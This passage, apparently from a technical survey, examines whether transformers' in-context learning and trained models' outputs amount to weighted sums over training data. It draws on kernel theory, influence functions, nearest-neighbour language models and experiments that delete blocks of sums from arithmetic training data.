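exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w_t·xᵢ)² / 2σ²),

divides by the total, and averages the tasks' predictions w_t·x. This memorising predictor has the Nadaraya-Watson form. The Gaussian kernel compares the labels in the prompt with those that task t would give, σ is the bandwidth, and w_t·x is the stored output. If tasks can instead have any coefficients drawn from a bell curve, the best predictor is ridge regression on the demonstrations, which is the generalising predictor.

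Suppose a model was trained on only two tasks, lines through zero with slopes 8 and 13, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. For the three-point example, the memorising predictor gives slope 8 a weight of 0.80 and slope 13 a weight of 0.20. The table shows how its prediction at x = 6 changes as one label is varied.

| Label at x = 3 | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression through zero, negligible penalty |
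|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| 40 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| 50 | 78.0 | 85.7 |

Ridge regression is a linear smoother, so each increase of 10 in the label adds the same amount, 12.9, to its prediction. For the memorising predictor, the first increase adds 23.8 and the second adds 0.3. Its weights depend on the labels, so it is not a linear smoother over the demonstrations.

The memorising predictor's answers stay within the range of its training tasks' predictions. At x = 6, its answer lies between 48 and 78 whatever the prompt contains. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the weight goes to slope 8, and the predictor becomes a nearest-neighbour search among tasks. Longer prompts also concentrate the weight, because the squared errors add up across examples.

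The memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a model trained on a fixed set of tasks should learn it. This makes it puzzling that some of these models learn to solve new tasks.

### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million. Each task had eight random coefficients, and each prompt had up to 16 demonstrations. The inputs and noise were new in every prompt, so only the tasks recurred.

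With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely followed those of the memorising predictor, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more prompts per task made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. The memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks at this threshold, so the two predictors had not simply converged.

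A transformer that can't store thousands of tasks precisely might still average over approximate versions of them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each remembered task with a range of similar tasks, choosing the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than averaging over these ranges, which is good evidence against this form of task averaging.

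The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A penalty on large weights lowered it. In small transformers, adding layers or widening the vectors raised it, as one would expect if a larger model can memorise more tasks.

A model that can't memorise needs far fewer training tasks to generalise to new ones. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) describes a single linear attention layer that, in the limit of long prompts and plentiful training data, does equally well on old and new tasks once the number of training tasks reaches the number of inputs. The layer learns one matrix that corrects the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and cannot store a list of tasks. So the transformer experiments probably needed thousands of tasks to stop a capable model from memorising, rather than to teach it regression.

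Letey's limit is an idealisation. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), linear attention trained on ten tasks with ten inputs got worse at new tasks during training, but with 100 tasks it improved steadily.

### Learning from the prompt and then losing it

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning can disappear with further training. They trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters, with eight labelled images in each prompt. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from a matching image in the prompt or recall it from training. They tested which it did by using prompts with randomly reassigned labels.

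Accuracy on these test prompts rose well above chance, then declined while the training loss was still falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, too soon to see the decline, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The model here replaced in-context learning with a memory of each character's label, not with an average over tasks.

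The same fading occurs in linear regression. When trained on an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first approaches ridge regression and then moves towards the memorising predictor. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, credit Panwar and colleagues with first observing this.

In language models, the change goes back and forth. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus saved during training. When the demonstrations had flipped labels, successive versions often switched between following the prompt and keeping the usual meaning of the labels, while accuracy with correct labels was stable. In another test, the answers to the arithmetic problems in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 solved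 the next problem 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. When it failed at 2.19 trillion, it continued the sequence instead of solving the problem. That also requires reading the prompt, so only the flipped-label test shows a switch between the prompt and stored knowledge.

### Why a model would generalise first

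Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a transformer's answer as a mixture of the two predictors. The memorising predictor gets a share p, which depends on the number of training steps N:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and ridge regression gets most of the weight. Later, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, since it must list them all, so memorising takes longer. The two predictors have equal weight when N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were one half, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the training needed.

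Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with standard compression programs. They fitted only α, γ and an exponent that sets how heavily complexity counts. In linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks.

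The fit is very good, but it covers only prompts from the training tasks, and the preference for simple solutions is an assumption. A mixture that matches the outputs also doesn't show that the network contains two separate procedures.

For sequences generated by random processes, there is more direct evidence of separate procedures. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports an experiment in which the task vector from a sequence generated by one process was inserted while the network read a sequence from another. A network that had memorised its training processes then predicted according to the process that supplied the vector, so it did use the prompt to select among stored tasks.

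The same work attributes early generalisation to how quickly competing circuits form. With more than about 94 training processes, the circuit that generalises best formed before the memorising circuit could become dominant. When the researchers slowed only the generalising circuit's learning, this threshold roughly doubled.

It is still unclear whether generalisation lasts when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues' small transformer gave answers closest to ridge regression after a training time that grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to 1,024 tasks. With more tasks than the small model's threshold, the answers were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps. Raventós and colleagues conclude that these models learn differently and are not merely undertrained. Wurgaft and colleagues find a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. The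 work on random processes estimates that its network would never memorise more than about 7,000 processes, but this figure is extrapolated from how long the network took to memorise shorter lists.

### A kernel machine that generalises and then memorises

Turnbull and Simon show that a model can generalise and then memorise without forming any circuits. Their model is the kernel ridge regression over stored training prompts described earlier. It treats each prompt as one long vector of inputs and labels, and uses a fixed similarity measure.

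To work out what this machine learns, they break the memorising predictor into polynomials of increasing degree in the numbers in the prompt. The degree-one part applies the average training task to the query. If that average is zero and the tasks vary equally in all directions, the main degree-three part is approximately

d/(L + d + 1) · Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x),

where L is the number of demonstrations and d the number of inputs. Each term multiplies a label, an input and the query, which makes the degree three. Apart from the constant in front, this is the sum that linear attention computes and that one step of gradient descent gives.

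The higher-degree parts multiply several labels together. They depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness (how lopsided their distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The tasks are drawn from a bell curve, which has no skewness or excess kurtosis, so ridge regression doesn't use these parts. But a finite set of tasks has some of both by chance, and a model can use these irregularities to recognise the tasks it was trained on.

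Kernels of this kind learn the low-degree parts from fewer examples than the high-degree ones. As the number of stored prompts grows, the machine first predicts from the average task, then approximates ridge regression, and finally memorises. The generalising predictor is roughly the memorising predictor with its high-degree parts removed. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation here is a form of underfitting, an explanation that Raventós and colleagues had argued against.

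The approximation can be quite loose. The degree-three part recovers, on average, a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients. With d = 8 inputs and L = 16 demonstrations, that is 64%. A degree-five part can add another 21% if the training tasks have no skewness.

Their kernel experiment used 16 tasks and up to 50,000 stored prompts. The measured errors matched the theory well, but the theory predicted memorisation only with far more prompts. To reach memorisation, they trained a network with a frozen first layer, which approximates a kernel machine. With eight training tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell until it had seen roughly a million prompts and rose again after about ten million.

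The fixed features in these experiments were still tailored to the task. The kernel multiplies the similarity of the demonstrations by the dot product of the two queries, so its predictions are always linear in the query. For the experiment with 16 tasks, Turnbull and Simon also adjusted the inputs in each prompt so that the simple sum above would be exactly proportional to the least-squares answer. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way given enough data.

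### Changing the tasks but not their number

If this theory is right, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random set resembles a bell curve more closely. Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four tasks and three inputs. They chose tasks that averaged zero and varied equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Their frozen-feature network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after nearly a billion prompts.

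They then trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on sets of 256 tasks. All the sets had the same average and the same spread in every direction, but different kurtosis. With an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then memorised. With 30% of the usual kurtosis it generalised for longer, and with none it generalised until training ended.

This experiment is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond kernel machines, because it changed the proposed cause while keeping the number of tasks constant. The ordinary set also had some skewness, unlike the other two, so the cleanest comparison is between reduced kurtosis and zero kurtosis. Training lasted 300,000 steps, and the theory predicts that the last transformer would also memorise if trained for longer.

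If generalising is a truncated version of memorising, removing part of a memorised solution should restore some generalisation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports such a recovery in a transformer that had memorised its regression tasks. Keeping only the weight directions that most affect the output closed about half the gap on new tasks between this model and its best earlier version, and made performance on the memorised tasks worse. However, applying the same method to the attention layer only did harm, and a network with two competing circuits could show the same recovery.

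### What this implies for language

Turnbull and Simon's result shows that solving a new task from a prompt is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned new features or built a circuit for learning. The claim that a language model does more than take a weighted sum over stored prompts needs evidence from inside the model or from tasks on which such a sum would fail.

The result does not imply that language models work this way, or that they could do without feature learning. Turnbull and Simon restrict their theory to linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and note that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. In linear regression, comparing the raw numbers already gives a useful measure of similarity, but comparing raw words does not. A kernel that compared words would treat "The plot drags" and "a tedious two hours" as unrelated, however many film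 reviews it had stored. A language model therefore has to learn most of its similarity measure, and whether averaging with a learned measure still explains competence away is a separate dispute.

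## Is a trained model's output a weighted sum over its training data?

Turnbull and Simon's kernel machine stores its training prompts and compares every new prompt with them, whereas a language model keeps only its weights. Yet we can write the output of any model trained by gradient descent as a sum with one term for each training example. The similarity in this sum is between gradients, not texts, and the sum need not be an average.

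### From training steps to a sum

The gradient of a model's output at an input x, written ∇f(x), lists how fast the output changes as each weight increases. A training step on example i moves the weights along ∇f(xᵢ), by an amount proportional to the model's current error on that example. The step also changes the output at x if the dot product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(xᵢ) isn't zero.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these changes over the whole of training. With squared error and very small steps, the weights move at the rate Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ). Taking the dot product of this rate with ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output at x changes:

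df(x)/dt = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) [∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)],

where t is training time. The path kernel K(x, xᵢ) is the total of the overlap in square brackets from the start of training to the end. The trained model's output is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the untrained model and aᵢ is the average error on example i during training, with each moment weighted by the overlap at that moment. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the result to learning rates that change during training.

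The model f(x) = wx, with w starting at zero, can be fitted to the three-point example by gradient descent, which raises w to 10. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so the overlap between the query x = 6 and a stored input xᵢ is 6xᵢ. The points at 1, 2 and 3 contribute 4.3, 17.1 and 38.6 to the prediction, for a total of 60.

This model has learned the rule exactly, but its output is still a sum over its training examples. The range limit doesn't apply, because overlaps can be negative and need not sum to one. The sum is also over errors rather than stored outputs, so an example adds nothing more once the model gets it right.

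Inputs can have similar gradients without being similar themselves. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which can be far apart and still have nearly the same gradient. He also draws the stronger conclusion that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and he doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. On this account, the features are the gradients of a function chosen in advance, and training only selects among them.

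A deep network's gradients change as its weights do, so training helps determine which inputs count as similar. Changing one training label changes the path the weights take, which changes how much the gradients for different inputs overlap later in training. A deep network is therefore not generally a linear smoother over its training data. A weighted sum over the training data can also be written for every model trained by gradient descent, so researchers dispute whether it explains any particular model's success.

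### Coefficients that depend on the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example's coefficient is the same for every query. Domingos concedes that his coefficients aᵢ vary with the query, because the query's gradient determines which moments of training count most.

Suppose the model's error on a training example is 10 in the first half of training and 2 in the second. The example's coefficient is then 10 for a query whose gradient overlaps with the example's only in the first half, and 2 for a query whose gradient overlaps only in the second. If a third query has an overlap of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, its path kernel with the example is zero, but the example still contributes 10 − 2 = 8 to the output, so no coefficient can produce the correct contribution.

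*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes both this problem and the assumption of very small steps. In a real training step, the weights move in a straight line, in a direction fixed by the gradients at the start of the step. Bell and colleagues therefore hold each training example's gradient at its starting value and average the query's gradient along the line. The exact change in output for that step is the overlap of these two gradients, multiplied by a coefficient and summed over the training examples. The coefficient doesn't depend on the query, because it is minus the learning rate times the slope of the training example's loss at the start of the step.

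Each step still has its own list of coefficients, so the general result is a sum of many kernel machines, one per step. Bell and colleagues reduce this sum to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss normally used for language models. Cross-entropy is minus the log-probability of the correct label. If we treat the log-probabilities as the network's outputs, the slope of the loss is always −1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, so the coefficients depend only on the labels.

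The formula still includes the model's errors, but they are now inside the kernel, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches one. Bell and colleagues accept that the kernel then contains nearly all the information the network uses.

Their kernel reproduced the outputs of a small network that sorted points into three clusters, to within the computer's rounding error. On images of handwritten digits, a close match required evaluating the query's gradient at 200 points along each training step. Using only one point, as earlier approximations did, gave a poor match. In the three-cluster network, the kernel values were not proportional to the distance between the query and the training points. The network's predictions also stayed confident far from the training data, which would be surprising if similarity simply meant closeness.

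Computing this kernel requires the model's weights at every training step and a gradient for every training example, which would be impractical for a large language model. The usual training methods also differ from plain gradient descent. *ExPLAIND* (2025) extends the exact sum to a family of methods that includes Adam, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones, and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay adds a term to the sum that does not correspond to any training example.

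### When features stay nearly fixed

If the gradients don't change during training, the coefficients aᵢ in Domingos's formula are the same for all queries. This is because the overlap with the query is then constant, so it cancels from the average that defines aᵢ.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that this happens in fully connected networks as their layers become infinitely wide, given random starting weights and a particular scaling. The neural tangent kernel is the overlap ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ), which in this limit stays at its starting value. In a very wide layer, each neuron's response barely changes during training, although the combined effect of all the small changes is large. For squared error, such a network trained to the end predicts

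f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀),

where K holds the kernel values between training inputs, k(x) holds their values with the query, and f₀ inside the brackets holds the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel ridge regression without a penalty, fitted to what the untrained network gets wrong. In this special case, the trained network really is a linear smoother, apart from a contribution from its starting state.

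Pretraining a language model doesn't meet the conditions for describing it as kernel regression with a fixed kernel. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists these conditions, which include infinitely small training steps and weights that stay close to their starting values. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) calls fixed-kernel descriptions incomplete for networks of finite width, because their kernel may change with the data. A network that started with random weights and kept its features fixed would also have little chance to learn which texts are similar.

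Fine-tuning is a more promising case, because pretraining has already produced useful features. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) with RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 language model that fills in blanks. They used the overlaps between the pretrained model's gradients as a fixed kernel, and compared the resulting classifier with an ordinarily fine-tuned model on 14 tasks. Most tasks came with a prompt, such as a review followed by "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". The table gives some of the results with 64 training examples per label.

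| Task | Fine-tuned model | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the gradients stayed nearly fixed and whether the output changed roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, because fine-tuning and the kernel could reach similar accuracy in different ways. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests. The thresholds were lenient, though, since a straight-line approximation passed if it reproduced half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

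Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to unnatural prompts. The prompt for classifying questions by type was just a colon, and the prompt for MNLI and SNLI joined two sentences with the word "Maybe", so the result was often ungrammatical. When they removed the prompts from tasks where the kernel had been within three points of fine-tuning, the gap grew to as much as 16 points, which supports this explanation. Their theory also predicts that a model that can nearly do a task already needs only a small change, which leaves its features almost the same.

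Later work on larger models supports a weaker version of the claim. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning large language models changed the kernel but kept its direction stable, as measured by the cosine similarity between the whole kernel before and after. This measure can hide important changes. If two examples each have a similarity of 1 with themselves, and their similarity to each other falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.99.

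*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable for pretrained transformers that are wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains kernel-like behaviour by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, and reports that this behaviour doesn't always appear without that constraint. In all these cases the stored examples are the fine-tuning data, and the similarity measure comes from pretraining. Even if kernel regression matched the fine-tuned model perfectly, it would not explain how pretraining produced that measure.

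### Which training documents carry weight?

Influence functions offer a cheaper way to estimate how much a training document matters, because they need only the final model. They estimate how the log-probability of an answer would change if training had included an extra copy of a document z:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weights θ, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, so directions in which the other training data constrain the weights tightly count for less. This is again an overlap between two gradients, but it measures how the answer would change if the document were removed, which can differ from how much the model used the document. In least-squares regression, a point that lies on the fitted line has no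 influence, even though the line may depend on it. This agrees with the deletion test, in which removing one of three points did not move the line.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The influence was uneven but widely spread. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of text passages accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. For the eight prompts they plotted for the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, the level that would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. So these answers did not come from copying a handful of passages. A smoother with a wide bandwidth would produce the same spread, and so would a model that had learned a rule from many documents.

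The kind of similarity between a prompt and its influential passages changed with model size. One prompt was a word problem about a girl who sold hair clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential passage came from a lawsuit about the metal clips on a lift. For the largest, one of the most influential passages worked out the average number of friends in a group. English passages also had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers to the same prompts in Korean or Turkish, but their influence increased with model size. Prompts about simple facts were an exception, because their most influential passages often contained the needed information at every model size.

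Even in the largest models, a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A measure that counted shared words or topics would not predict this. It is less surprising if the stored examples are contexts paired with the tokens that follow them, since a passage in the reverse order has the answer as the context and the prompt as what follows.

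Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how two Cohere models answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. For each of 80 answers per model, they ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on that answer. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

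The sample itself partly explains this contrast, because documents containing the answers could not often rank highly if the sample rarely included them, however the model worked. When Ruis and colleagues searched the other documents by keyword, they found some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. They found even less for the other mathematical tasks.

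The correlations between questions are better evidence. A document that influenced the model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions, and for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Documents that gave the method for calculating a slope, as code or as a formula, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. If the output is a weighted sum over documents, the weights here seem to depend more on the method of solution than on the numbers or the answer. However, some of the correlation came from the format of the reasoning steps, and the calculation ignored the influence of training on the attention layers.

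### Do influence scores find the right documents?

All these findings depend on influence functions working on language models, but Grosse and colleagues warn that these functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions in *Under the Influence* (2026) by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, then checked whether the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the relevant fact or pattern.

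For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% did in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia.

Influence scores can detect more than shared words. *DATE-LM* (2025) notes that in earlier tests, keyword search often beat them at finding the sources of facts. When it changed the test so that shared words no longer revealed the source, the influence-based methods did better.

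A model's knowledge of a fact also seems to depend on text that doesn't state it. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, 66% of the most influential sentences named only one of the two things that a fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Part of the 66% is an artefact, because the method inflated the scores of very short sentences. But when the model was retrained without the sentences that named both things, and without most of those that named a rarer one, it lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had known and still kept about 60%. It may have guessed these from related facts, though the filter may also have missed sentences that used other names.

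The test models were much smaller than the ones Grosse and colleagues studied, whose results suggest that influence becomes more abstract as models get larger. The strongest models of 2026 may therefore draw even less on documents that look like the query, but nobody has measured this.

### Adding a neighbour vote

The kNN-LM, the language model with a lookup table, gives a share λ of its prediction to a vote by stored training contexts. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) writes the vote as

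p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σⱼ 1(vⱼ = y) exp(−dⱼ/τ),

where the sum covers the k nearest stored contexts, vⱼ is the token that followed context j, and dⱼ is its squared distance from the current context. The temperature τ sets the bandwidth. Suppose three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 were followed by "Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris". With τ = 1, "Paris" gets 74% of the vote. If the ordinary model gives it a probability of 30% and λ is 0.25, the mixed probability is 41%.

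*Generalization through Memorization* reports that the vote lowered perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles by 2.9 points, to 15.79. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The improvement was most noticeable for rare patterns such as facts. The stored contexts came from the same text that had trained the model, so the vote added no new data. If the model's own predictions had already equalled this vote, mixing the two would not have lowered perplexity.

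*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* recovered 55% of the gain without any lookup, by combining predictions from two of the model's internal vectors, one from an attention layer and one from a feed-forward layer. So the gain may not have come entirely from remembering examples. The temperature was also crucial. An approximate search for neighbours worked better than an exact one, perhaps because its errors kept the system from relying too heavily on particular examples.

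The table isn't essential either. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that it takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for a small model and the Wikipedia collection, and replaces it with a compact network trained to produce the vote directly from the model's internal vector. A network can therefore approximate a neighbour vote using only its weights, so an ordinary language model's lack of a table doesn't rule out averaging over training contexts.

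The vote among similar contexts helps with recall much more than with reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LMs on tasks from sentiment classification to questions that require several facts. The systems did well when patterns in the input were enough to determine the output, but struggled when they had to combine pieces of information. They still gave wrong answers even with perfect retrieval. For example, to answer a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, a system may need one document that names the author and another that gives the birthplace. The vote can supply either fact, but has no step that uses the first to look up the second.

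## Do transformers do arithmetic from similar cases or from rules?

Arithmetic suits this question because a short rule gives every answer and researchers can list all the cases a model might have stored. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of sums from language models' training data and tested whether the models could still solve them. Other researchers have looked inside models for the parts that do addition.

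### Deleting a square of sums

Hu and colleagues call a model's reasoning case-based if its accuracy on a question drops sharply when similar cases are left out of training, and rule-based if leaving them out makes little difference. This definition is based only on behaviour, so a model can be case-based without looking up stored cases.

Rule-based reasoning needs some memory too. Someone who adds 42 and 57 digit by digit has to remember that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call these remembered facts unit rules. If a model can answer 42 + 57 only because that sum was in its training data, the whole sum is the unit rule. Hu and colleagues count reasoning as rule-based if it needs a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover.

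In the main experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70% of the 10,000 sums, it got all the others right. In another test, it was trained on every sum except the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. These sums form a square in the grid of all sums. GPT-2 could do those near the edges of the square but failed on those deep inside it, even though it had seen more than 95% of all sums, including sums that paired each number from 40 to 60 with numbers outside that range.

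Similar holes appeared in addition in base 9, in the formula a + 2b + 3, in word problems about chickens and rabbits, and in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Moving the square or repeating the rarer numbers more often in training didn't remove the hole, but shrinking the square did. With a side length of 10, GPT-2 got every deleted sum right.

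GPT-2 is relying on cases here, but it doesn't seem to be doing kernel regression over pairs of numbers. The four sums closest to 47 + 48 have the answers 94 and 96, so a vote among them can't produce 95, yet GPT-2 got such sums right when the training data was a random sample. Averaging the answers as numbers doesn't match its errors either, because GPT-2 failed in the middle of the square and succeeded near the edges. Averaging would give almost exactly 100 for 50 + 50, at the centre, because the errors from opposite sides cancel out, and would go wrong near the edges, where the closest sums all lie on one side.

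### Distance or missing digits?

In the experiment, cases count as similar if they are close on the number line, but a large square also removes whole combinations of digits from the training data. The square from 40 to 60 contains every sum of two numbers in the forties, so GPT-2 was never trained on 4 + 4 in the tens column. Any square with a side of 20 or more removes at least one such combination, wherever it is. A square from 45 to 55 removes none, since sums like 41 + 42 keep 4 + 4 in the training data. The tests of size and position therefore can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of missing digit combinations.

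GPT-2's success near the edges is evidence that its errors depend on distance from the training examples, because the digit combinations were missing there too. The errors of a larger model, however, suggest that missing digit combinations matter. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from scratch on base-9 addition with a larger square removed. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it answered 501, 502 and 503 instead of 801, 802 and 803. Only the first digit of each answer is wrong. The deleted square contained every pair of three-digit numbers that both begin with 4, so 4 + 4 never appeared in the first column during training.

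### Writing out the steps

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each step of an addition before the answer, a technique called a scratchpad. The model's accuracy inside large squares rose, and the hole shrank to triangles bordered by the line where a column starts to carry.

For 47 + 48, the steps are 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. No training example contained 4 + 4 + 1, because the ones column never receives a carry and the deleted square contained all the sums of two numbers in the forties. The model failed on 47 + 48. It could do 42 + 43, because training sums such as 14 + 24 included 4 + 4 = 8 in the ones column.

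Hu and colleagues conclude that the model mechanically recites steps it has seen, which they count as case-based reasoning. By their own definition, though, this is close to rule-based reasoning. Each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible steps, and a modest training set covers them. When the experiment removed a few of these steps from the training data, the model failed on sums that needed them. This failure shows that GPT-2 had stored 4 + 4 + 1 as a single fact, where a person would add 4 and 4 and then 1.

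### Giving the model the rule

In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues put the rule in the prompt as a short program that adds two numbers digit by digit. They trained models to copy each line of the program before executing it, and to write down the new value of every variable. They call this rule-following fine-tuning.

After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 was over 95% accurate on sums of 12-digit numbers, far better than after training on scratchpads or direct answers. Llama-2-7B needed at least 150,000 examples to reach about 91% on nine-digit sums, and it got less than 40% with scratchpads.

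GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about addition in pretraining, and got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly. So the 100 examples mainly taught it to follow a procedure reliably. But there are nearly 10²⁴ pairs of 12-digit numbers, so the model could not have memorised enough whole sums to explain the result. It needs the 200 digit steps and a few list operations, such as removing the last digit. Some of the remaining errors came from those operations, as when a model removed two digits instead of one.

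Reciting the program mattered more than having it in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers left the program out of the prompt but still had the model recite each line, but it fell a lot when the model stopped reciting.

### Stronger models inside the gap

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a stronger model, GPT-3.5, on base-9 addition after deleting a square that contained 18.5% of the data. At the centre of that square, the closest training example differed by 150 in one of the two numbers. The model still got 97.5% of the deleted sums right, compared with almost 100% after training on a random sample.

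The result is better evidence that GPT-3.5 mostly did the sums without relying on nearby cases, although they read the remaining errors as a sign of case-based reasoning. The model also hadn't simply memorised base-9 sums in pretraining, since it got fewer than 9% of three-digit sums right without examples.

They found no obvious hole when they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, though its accuracy fell from 92% with four digits to 51% with six. When they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole returned. The rule is the same in both versions, so the model must have relied on something it had learned about ordinary digits.

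Hu and colleagues add that, with ordinary digits, the model may have relied on cases other than the ones they deleted. Testing this would require specifying those cases.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, repeated the test on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using modular addition and the formula a + 2b + 3. Its accuracy in the middle of the square dropped to nearly zero. They also modified a transformer of the same size to pass sines and cosines of its internal vectors to the attention layers, which makes repeating patterns easier to learn. This model showed no obvious drop in accuracy there on either task. Nobody seems to have published a deletion test on the leading models of 2026. Such a test would require control over their training data.

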